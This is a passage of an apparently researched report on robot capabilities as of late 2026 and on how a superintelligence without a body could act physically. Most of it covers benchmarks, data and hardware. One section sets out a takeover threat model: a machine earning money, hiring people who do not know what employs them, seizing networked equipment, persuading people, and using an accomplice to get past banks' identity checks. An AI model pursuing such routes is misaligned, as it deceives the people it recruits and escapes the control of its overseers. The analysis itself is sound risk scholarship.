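The weakness of this method is that small errors build up. A gripper that drifts a centimetre to the left may reach a position that no demonstration covered. The model's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the gripper even further from the demonstrated positions. Demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections can help.

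Robots can also learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The robot can become better at the task than the person who demonstrated it, but practice wears out its parts, and someone may have to put the wrench back after each attempt. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported using reinforcement learning to speed up precise tasks with only a few hours of data. Practice is much easier in simulation, because software can run thousands of copies of the robot and reset them instantly.

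Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics experiment provides evidence about how much general knowledge helps a robot. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed the tasks, which included using a key and turning a sock inside out. The company took a model already trained on many robot tasks and gave it extra data for each new one, usually less than nine hours' worth. The model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A standard vision-language model without the earlier robot training never completed a task, even after the extra training.

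A vision-language model can probably describe how to use a key, so experience of movement seems to have been what was missing. However, the company was testing its own product, and it didn't try the most capable reasoning models.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have far less training data than vision-language models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need around 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset then held about one year of recordings.

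Simple arithmetic gives a result similar to Goldberg's, though Goldberg doesn't show every step. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. At those rates, a training set of 20 trillion tokens contains about 15 trillion words and takes 51 billion minutes to read, or about 97,500 years without sleep.

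Goldberg adds that if robot data kept accumulating at about one year's worth per year, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. He doesn't mean this as a forecast, since companies can add more robots and use other kinds of data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT* (2025) uses an example target of two trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. A robot collecting ten useful tokens a second would need about 6,300 years of continuous work to reach that target. The post multiplies this by ten to allow for wasted time and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

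It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots. It also assumes that simulation and videos of people each reduce the need for robot data tenfold:

| Sources of data | Time needed with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| Robots only | 70 years |
| Robots and simulation | 7 years |
| Robots, simulation and human video | 0.7 years, or about 8 months |

The post calls this "made-up math", and the last row holds only if simulation and video teach different things. If they overlap, or if neither conveys what touching an object feels like, the answer could be closer to 70 years. The fleet would also need varied work, because a thousand robots repeating one movement in similar warehouses would add little. The estimate is still a good reply to the 100,000-year figure because it shows how much that figure depends on the rate of data collection.

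A more basic objection is that people become dexterous with far less than 100,000 years of experience. A 30-year-old has lived for only about a billion seconds, including many spent asleep. The size of the data gap therefore depends on present learning methods, and a method closer to the brain's efficiency could greatly reduce it.

Goldberg himself expects general-purpose robots eventually. He wants companies to start with robots that do one useful job, then use data from that work to improve the robots and teach them related skills. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years as its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Those machines combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which means separate modules, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test individually. He has a commercial interest in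 this approach, but his machines do produce data while earning money. However, sorting parcels teaches a robot little about cooking or plumbing.

### Why simulated practice often fails in reality

Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, and Goldberg says even backflips are relatively easy to simulate. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because the points and edges where a gripper touches an object keep shifting, soft materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic roughness that is hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

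A robot trained in simulation can perform worse in the real world, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap. For example, a robot may practise a million times on a simulated nut that always slips at the same force, then fail on a greasy real one. One partial remedy is to vary friction, weight and lighting at random in the simulation, so that the robot learns movements that work across the whole range. But the extra variety may not help with behaviour that no setting reproduces, such as rust cracking under the wrench.

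Adding a little real data can make simulation more useful. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT* describes humanoid robot research that combined ten real demonstrations of a task with 1,000 simulated ones. Its author suspects that such a high ratio of simulated to real data won't work indefinitely.

### Touch is missing from the recordings

YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, according to Goldberg, and much of it shows people using their hands. But exact three-dimensional finger movements are difficult for software to recover from flat images. Video also doesn't record how hard people press.

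Rodney Brooks thinks this omission is crucial. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment he describes from Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. She could still see the match and feel forces in her muscles, so she had much more information than a video provides.

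She eventually lit the match, which shows that sight and practice can partly replace touch. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands. People also often have to find things by touch because they can't see them, such as keys at the bottom of a bag or the corroded nut behind the kitchen cabinet.

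Researchers have begun to record some of the missing information. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* (2025) describes a kitchen where volunteers chop vegetables and pour liquids while wearing sensors that record fingertip pressure as well as movement. This data is much slower to collect than online video, because someone has to wear the equipment for every hour recorded.

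### Can more data produce dexterity?

Figure and Tesla, two companies that make humanoid robots, planned in 2025 to train them largely on videos of people doing chores. They hoped to repeat the success of language models, which improved greatly when trained on more text. Brooks argues that this comparison is misleading because earlier successes started with data in a suitable form. For example, engineers separated speech into frequency bands before training models on it, using methods developed for sending voices down telephone lines, but there is no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.

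Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most robot models learn which movement should follow from the current sensor readings, but people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. His own company builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, though his argument doesn't depend on that.

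The case against Brooks depends on scaling. A scaling law is a measured relationship between the amount of training and performance, such as errors falling by the same proportion each time the data doubles. In the debate that MIT CSAIL reports, Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. This is encouraging, but Tedrake was only describing a trend. Establishing a scaling law would require measuring success rates at several dataset sizes and showing that the relationship holds for new objects and rooms.

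Physical Intelligence's results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Brooks. He had cited Holson's tasks as things any eight-year-old can do but humanoids could not, and three months later the company's robots could do several of them some of the time. But the robots had learned from recordings of robots at work, so their success does little to answer his objection to training on video alone.

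Tedrake also partly agrees with Brooks. He says applying language models directly to robots is not enough, and robots need sensors for force and touch. He expects to need both data and mathematical models, and says solving robotics "may take decades". The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether learning from the right data would be enough, and how soon anyone could collect it.

### Thinking too slowly

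A robot also has to react in time. A glass that slips out of its grip falls about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 20 centimetres in two tenths. If the robot's model takes half a second to process an image, the robot will react too late to catch the glass.

Larger models generally take longer to run, so designers have to balance better decisions against faster ones. If the model outputs a longer sequence of movements at once, it has more time to compute the next sequence, but the robot acts on old information for longer. Some robots compute the next sequence while carrying out the current one. Others pair a large, slow model that chooses the next step with a small, fast one that controls the arm. This pairing works when the slow model can predict what the fast one will need. It is less useful when something unexpected happens, such as the nut suddenly giving way and the wrench flying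 towards the tap.

### One hundred steps in a row

Physical jobs often consist of many steps that all have to succeed. If a repair has 100 steps and a robot completes each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To finish 99 repairs out of 100, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.99% of steps.

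The 37% chance of finishing applies only if any failure ruins the job. If the robot notices and corrects nine out of ten failures, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, and the chance of finishing rises to 90%. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making one-tenth as many mistakes. But this works only for mistakes the robot can undo, such as dropping a wrench, and not for ones like cracking a sink.

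People can also step in when a robot fails. Goldberg writes that Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person assists. This is cheap in a warehouse where one worker can look after several machines, but much less practical in a private kitchen.

High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* notes that developers can evaluate language models remotely, while robots need tests in the real world. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, the attempts take 100 hours of robot time, and the tester may have to repeat them whenever the model changes.

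### Worn fingers and heavy falls

Robot hands are still crude compared with human ones. According to Brooks, the usual robot hand is a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Physical Intelligence also ran into hardware limits that training could not remove. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

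Machines that move heavy things also can't shrink the way computer chips did. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now. Mass production, which the guess doesn't cover, might lower the price further.

Weight is also a safety problem. A robot scaled up to twice the height, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much. Brooks argues that its motors would need at least eight times the energy to keep it balanced. It would also fall from twice as high, releasing about 16 times as much energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A reader who appears to work on Digit, a humanoid, commented on the essay that factories can keep robots and people apart, and that a version safe to work beside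 people was about two years away. Wheels make falls less likely, but a robot still has to touch a person to help them out of bed.

### Where better reasoning would help

A system that reasoned much better could remove some of these obstacles. It might choose repairs that avoid delicate movements, work out why a grip failed, or decide which demonstrations would teach a robot the most. Physical Intelligence's robot managed the orange once it had a metal tool, and a good planner might think of using such a tool itself.

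The largest gain would probably come from better learning methods. Children become dexterous with far less data than language models use, so a machine that was superhuman at AI research might find a way to do the same. It could also write better simulators and estimate friction from fewer measurements. But it would still need some measurements, because many levels of friction can look the same on video.

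Better reasoning would do less to shorten the time that physical work takes. A superintelligence might design a stronger robotic finger in minutes, but someone would still have to build it and test how quickly it wears. At one grip every two seconds, a test of a million grips takes about 23 days.

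## How well do robots perform in late 2026?

Robots became much better at household chores in 2026, at least in simulation. In the main competition, the runner-up completed 41% of its attempts, up from 12% for the previous year's winner. Tests on real robots are rarer, and the robots' developers run most of them. Machines have beaten the best humans only at narrow physical tasks, such as racing a drone around a known course.

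### Chores in simulated homes

Researchers at Stanford University run the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which is the closest thing to an independent test of general household skill. Entrants supply software that controls a simulated robot with wheels, two arms and three cameras. The 2026 challenge had 100 full-length tasks in seven simulated homes, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The robot has to work for several minutes without human help.

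A robot completes a task only if it achieves every part of the goal. The organisers also give partial credit, called a Q-score. For example, a robot that puts away three of four plates would get a Q-score of 0.75.

The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of tasks on test cases that entrants hadn't seen (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Challenge Leaderboard*). *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team completed 41.2% on the equivalent test in 2026. Two other teams have published results from their own tests on the public cases. One, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes its system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The other, which won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, published its report as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues,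 2026).

| System | Who tested it | Attempts | Tasks completed | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | Organisers | 500 | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| 2026 second place (He and colleagues) | Organisers | 2,000 | 41.2% | 0.62 |
| 2026 Shanghai system | Its developers | 1,000 | 45.4% | 0.64 |
| 2026 ninth place (Larchenko and colleagues) | Its developers | 1,000 | 27.3% | 0.45 |

The developers' figures are a little less reliable, because developers could adjust their systems to suit the public cases. But the effect may be small, since He's team measured 40.9% in its own tests, almost the same as the official result.

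The rise from 12.4% to 41.2% isn't a clean measure of progress, since half of the 2026 tasks were new. Larchenko and colleagues compared results on the 50 tasks that appeared in both years. The Q-score of their learned controller rose from 0.26 to 0.37, a gain of over 40%, even though the robot had 25% less time. Their team, the previous winner, still fell to ninth place, so other teams must have improved a great deal.

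Chores are difficult partly because similar views can call for different actions. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot has put the food away. He and colleagues therefore gave their model images from the previous two seconds and used a second network to estimate how far the task had progressed. Their model is a "world action model", which learns to predict what the cameras will see next as well as which movements to make. The system also switches between versions trained specially for picking up, placing, opening and closing. The team didn't test every component separately, so it is unclear which helped most.

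Dexterity is still the main weakness. Larchenko's team reviewed failures on the same ten tasks in both years. Failures caused by doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to fewer than 7, and the robot fell over less often. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing, rose from about 30 to 32. This may be because the robot now gets further into each task and so attempts more of the difficult handwork.

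The challenge doesn't show how a robot would cope in an unfamiliar home, because entrants had 200 human demonstrations of every task and the test cases mostly rearranged familiar scenes. Even so, on a task that involved cooking bacon, the Q-score of Larchenko and colleagues' controller fell from 0.76 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten cases, the bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration, a change that a person who had cooked bacon 200 times would hardly notice. The lower shelf can't fully explain the drop, since the robot also failed in the other three cases.

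The time limit allows a rough comparison with human speed. Demonstrators took just under six minutes per task on average, and the software was allowed 1.5 times as long. However, the demonstrators operated the simulated robot by remote control, and a person using their own hands would probably be much faster. The limit also counts only time inside the simulation, which can pause while the software decides what to do.

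### A language model at the controls

In Physical Intelligence's 2025 Robot Olympics experiment, a standard vision-language model without earlier robot training never completed a task. A year later, researchers got much better results by letting GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control robots through software tools.

Larchenko and colleagues first let Astra practise each task on training cases. Astra saved the simulated scene just before a difficult step, tried the step, and checked which parts of the goal it had achieved. If it kept failing, it compared its movements with those in the human demonstrations and tried again. Once a step worked, Astra recorded the exact commands and measurements. During the test, it could use these notes but could no longer reset the scene. It chose targets, such as a position for the gripper, and conventional control software moved the joints.

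The team used Astra for 14 tasks in the competition, where its average Q-score was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for the learned controller. In one task, installing smoke detectors, Astra scored a perfect 1.0 and the learned controller scored 0.10. The team had picked tasks on which the learned controller was weak, so the gap across all 100 tasks would almost certainly be smaller. Still, Astra's success is good evidence that better reasoning can partly make up for a lack of experience with movement.

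It was also very slow. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the same events would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was thinking, but bacon in a real pan would have kept cooking and burned.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests the same approach on 12 benchmarks, including tabletop work, humanoids and robotic hands. The researchers let Astra study demonstrations beforehand and, on most of the benchmarks, take up to ten times as many steps as the official limit. On RoboDojo, a set of manipulation tasks, the extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate to 81.9%, because it could notice a failed action and try something else. That score isn't comparable with the score of a robot held to the normal limit.

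The preparation is expensive too. He and colleagues report that another research team's system, which used Astra with prepared notes, completed 37% of the BEHAVIOR tasks when given one attempt at each. Preparing for and attempting each task took over 400 minutes and more than 70 million tokens. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens, which puts the cost at about $70 per task. Later attempts at the same task would be cheaper because the notes can be reused.

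The software around a model also matters when the model is smaller. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares three systems on five BEHAVIOR tasks, with 20 attempts at each task. On its own, Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 succeeded in seven of its 100 attempts. A system in which AI agents direct trained controllers succeeded in 37, though its designers ran the test themselves.

### Tests on real robots

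*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports trials of Astra on eight real robot configurations, including single arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. A simulated robot can fail repeatedly without doing damage, but on real robots, safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time prevented Astra from taking more steps until it succeeded. Astra did particularly well at picking things up from a table but had more trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It sometimes moved a camera to get a better view before acting, which its developers did not have to program for each robot.

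The same researchers built a prototype test in which the simulated world keeps moving while the model thinks. The tasks are based on everyday human needs, and the model receives no demonstrations. Astra sometimes left a refrigerator open after using it, and struggled to figure out how unfamiliar mechanisms worked. The scene sometimes changed before it had decided what to do. A faster controller that reasons less might do better in such cases, so it may be best for Astra to plan and another model to control the movements. In the researchers' tests, this combination improved performance, but frequent checking by Astra was costly.

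The Shanghai group tested its own robot model on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials per task. The tasks included storing objects, preparing food and using tools. The model succeeded in 139 of 240 trials, or 58%, compared with 27% for π0.5. The same model succeeded in 94% of short two-armed tasks in a simulator called RoboTwin 2.0. The gap of 36 percentage points is a reason not to use simulator scores to predict how a robot will do in a kitchen, but because the real and simulated tasks were different, it doesn't measure how much harder real conditions are.

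The most encouraging result in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* is that a robot recovered from mistakes far more often when its model had an added component that took account of what had just happened. The robot made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes, and the paper studied two steps in which it handled the filter. After a failure, the ordinary model succeeded on a retry in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other, presumably because it tended to repeat whatever had gone wrong. With the added component, it succeeded in 94 and 82. These are only two steps of one recipe, but reliable recovery would make long jobs far more practical.

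### What the robot companies have shown

Company demonstrations show what a robot can do at least once, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it fails.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service that lets other businesses adapt its latest models to their own robots. The businesses supply the data and the robots, while Physical Intelligence trains and hosts the models on computers it manages. In one example, a wheel loader with nobody inside scoops material into a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah. In another, a two-armed robot smooths the edges of parts used to build robots like itself, after four days of work by its maker. The variety is impressive, and some of the machines are doing paid work. But Physical Intelligence selected the examples, and the wheel loader video runs at twice real speed.

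Google DeepMind's latest robot model controls a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. The model can also tie knots and seal a plastic bag using five-fingered hands. A related version can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Parada acknowledges that the robots need to move faster, but doesn't give the number of attempts, the success rate or how often a person had to step in.

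Physical Intelligence published more figures for π0.7, a model it released in April. With π0.7, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried to fold a shirt with the same robot by remote control. This compares the software fairly with human control because both used the same arms, but it doesn't mean that the robot folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

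In another π0.7 test, a robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person guided it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The model also couldn't carry out a long job, such as making toast, from a single instruction.

It is unclear how new the air fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found two episodes in its training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with recordings from a public dataset. The company considers these quite different from the test. The Decoder points out that in the public recordings a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very similar to the test. Physical Intelligence concedes that, with so much varied data, it can hardly be certain which tasks are new. Language model benchmarks have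 the same problem when models may have memorised the answers.

### Drones, table tennis and running

The clearest superhuman physical feat is still narrow. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Swift flew using only its onboard camera, motion sensor and computer. It had learned by trial and error in a simulation, which the researchers made more accurate with measurements from real flights.

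Like a chess program, Swift had one task with a clear score, could practise as often as it needed to, and couldn't do any other job, such as delivering a parcel. The course had seven gates, and Swift was given their positions in advance. Drone racing also avoids physical contact, the hardest part of robotics, because a drone only has to fly without touching anything. Human pilots could sometimes hit a gate and carry on, but Swift had not learned to recover from a crash.

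Table tennis is harder in one respect, because an opponent keeps looking for weaknesses. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people of varying ability. It won 13 matches, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. The robot was a decent opponent but couldn't serve, so the researchers had to change the rules. These results are two years old, so we can't infer much from them about the limits of current robots.

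Beijing's 2026 half-marathon for humanoids tested how well their motors, joints and batteries held up over 21 kilometres, but the robots didn't have to pick anything up or work out what needed doing. Even a time faster than any human runner's would therefore be poor evidence that the winner could tidy a room, just as a car's speed isn't evidence of general physical ability.

### Robots at work

Driverless taxis are the most mature case of AI acting among the public without a person at the controls. By May 2025, Waymo was already operating them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sexton, 2025, *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*). Driving is difficult but narrower than housework, because a car has only a few controls, follows fairly standard road rules and, like a racing drone, mostly has to avoid touching things.

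Rare events are the main problem for driverless cars. Sexton notes that erratic drivers and extreme weather are not that uncommon over a car's lifetime, and expects humanoids to face unusual situations too. He thinks the consequences will be less serious because humanoids are lighter and slower than cars. That is true of collisions in the street. But a car can usually stop when it can't interpret a situation, whereas a humanoid that loses power while helping someone out of bed may fall on them.

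Most robots at work today are much simpler. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around five million, mostly single-purpose machines that repeat tasks such as spraying paint. They describe more versatile AI robots as still "glitchy". (Brady is also credited on Gemini Robotics 2, so this isn't the view of a hostile outsider.)

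Humanoid shipments are growing quickly from a low base. Rachman and colleagues put them at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026 by Yano Research, a market research firm. Shipments would then have grown 33-fold in two years but would still equal less than 2% of the number of industrial robots in use. Shipments are a poor measure of useful work, because a humanoid in a research laboratory counts the same as one that works a full shift in a factory. They also don't measure how much of the time a person operates the robot remotely.

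Revenue would be better evidence, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a robot that doesn't work. In late October, Physical Intelligence was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Its robots may still be ready, since a company can have good technology before it starts charging for it, but the valuation reflects investors' hopes for the robots more than current earnings.

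### Comparing robots with language models

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, offers a rough way to compare robots with language models. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations took about six minutes on average, and the 2026 runner-up completed 41% of the tasks, which suggests a time horizon of a few minutes. Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's mostly software tasks. On these figures, the language model's time horizon would be more than 100 times as long.

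That ratio means very little. METR times skilled people working with their usual tools, while BEHAVIOR's times come from people steering a robot remotely. If the average chore takes two minutes by hand, using that time instead would cut the robot's horizon to a third. BEHAVIOR entrants also get 200 worked examples of each task, which METR doesn't give its models, and they would probably do much worse without them.

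A robot's score also depends on its body. With the same software, a better gripper could raise the success rate and a worse one could reduce it to zero. A language model's score depends on the software around it, as Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed, but the problem is milder because engineers can change that software in an afternoon. The human standard also varies between tests. Swift raced against champions, π0.7 had to match remote operators, and BEHAVIOR only checks whether the robot has finished the chore. Because both the bodies and the standards differ, no single number could combine these results fairly.

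Comparing one model's results on different tasks avoids some of these difficulties. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 research-level problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, a score that few mathematicians, if any, could match. Using prepared notes and a simulated robot, it completed 37 of 100 household chores, most of which an ordinary adult could do by hand without preparation.

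## What could a superintelligence without a body do in the physical world?

A superintelligence could act in the physical world before good robots exist by hiring people. With a bank account and internet access, it could get a leaking sink fixed by booking a plumber. Company directors and heads of laboratories already get a great deal of physical work done through other people. Experts disagree about how much a machine could achieve this way.

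### Two views of the missing body

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a superintelligence could use persuasion, hacking and money to get people and machines to act for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On this view, lacking a body is at most a temporary inconvenience, because the machine could earn money online, hire people who don't know what is employing them, take over equipment connected to the internet, and eventually have better equipment built.

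Arvind Narayanan, who doubts Moravec's paradox, and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what a system can do from its power over its surroundings, and they expect AI to change the world only as fast as organisations and laws can absorb it. Genewein and colleagues mention this outcome as a real possibility, and say AGI would then matter no more than the internet or smartphones did.

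Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, falls somewhere between them. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has no body, but can order materials, direct people and operate existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. He thinks it could transform biology within a decade, but that physical and practical limits would prevent it from transforming the world in days.

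Amodei borrows the economic term "marginal returns", which means the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from another good idea. The returns to intelligence are therefore high for some tasks and close to zero for others, and they can change when another input stops being scarce.

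### Can a machine talk people into helping?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further these participants' ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

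| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

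The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. The AI's lead might therefore be much smaller by phone, where a machine can't usefully talk faster than people can listen.

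Getting physical work done requires people to act as well as agree. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had previously raised over £800,000 for the charity.

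This is good evidence that AI can get strangers to give money, but the sums were tiny and many people already support the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuading someone to give away part of a £1 bonus hardly tests that prediction, and is very different from persuading a technician to break the law.

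The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on how long the task takes. If the task is to open a valve this afternoon, it doesn't matter if the person who opens it changes their mind by winter. A project that takes years would require repeated persuasion, or wages. Wages are probably the more important route, since plumbers, for example, mostly work for pay. To pay people, a machine might need a human accomplice to get past banks' identity checks, like the one in Ma and Narayanan's example.

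### Instructions for beginners

A willing helper may still lack the skill to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps novices with such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the web. The other 76 had only the web. Participants worked alone on a series of biology procedures over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials to use.

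Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These are too few successes to tell much about the size of any effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate about three-quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

The intermediate results look better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells alive in a dish, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did so about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though it couldn't rule out that AI had no effect or made success less likely.

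Some of the trouble came from the models' advice, which was often wrong about the exact materials for one of the tasks. A better model could fix those errors, because they are cognitive. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could teach. Other failures may have had more to do with manual skill and observation. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the correct movements.

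The trial also tested an unusually hard way of getting laboratory work done, because it left people with no laboratory experience to work unsupervised for eight weeks. A machine with money could hire experienced technicians, who would need much less instruction but would also be more likely to notice if the work looked dangerous.

### GPT-5 runs a laboratory

A superintelligence without a body can also act through machines, if the work suits them. Laboratories are among the easiest places for an AI to act physically, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), because they already have instruments, written procedures and measurements, while a kitchen has few of these.

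In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, a process that combines DNA and the contents of broken-up cells with a mixture of chemicals. Small changes to the mixture can have large and unpredictable effects.

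GPT-5 proposed mixtures for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. A program then checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots filled the wells, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the fluorescent protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, it designed 480 plates with almost 30,000 different mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

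Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left nothing but two sugars in each well.

People did more than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures and prepared and loaded the materials. When GPT-5 noted that identical wells were giving different results, staff changed the chemical stocks so that the robots could measure them more accurately. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after staff had improved the DNA and the cell material and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. The $422 figure also comes from tests that people did by hand in small tubes.

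OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. When the researchers tried one of the improved mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached amounts visible in a standard test.

The robots checked GPT-5's results but not its explanations. Mixtures containing the compound spermidine typically produced about twice as much protein in the last round, and GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising the molecules involved. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an AI can follow a correct procedure, get a real measurement and still invent the reason for it. A cheaper mixture is useful even if nobody knows why it works, but a wrong explanation could misdirect the next project.

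Even the measurements may need an outside check. A 2023 paper reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the paper later needed a correction, after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

### When most of the work is waiting

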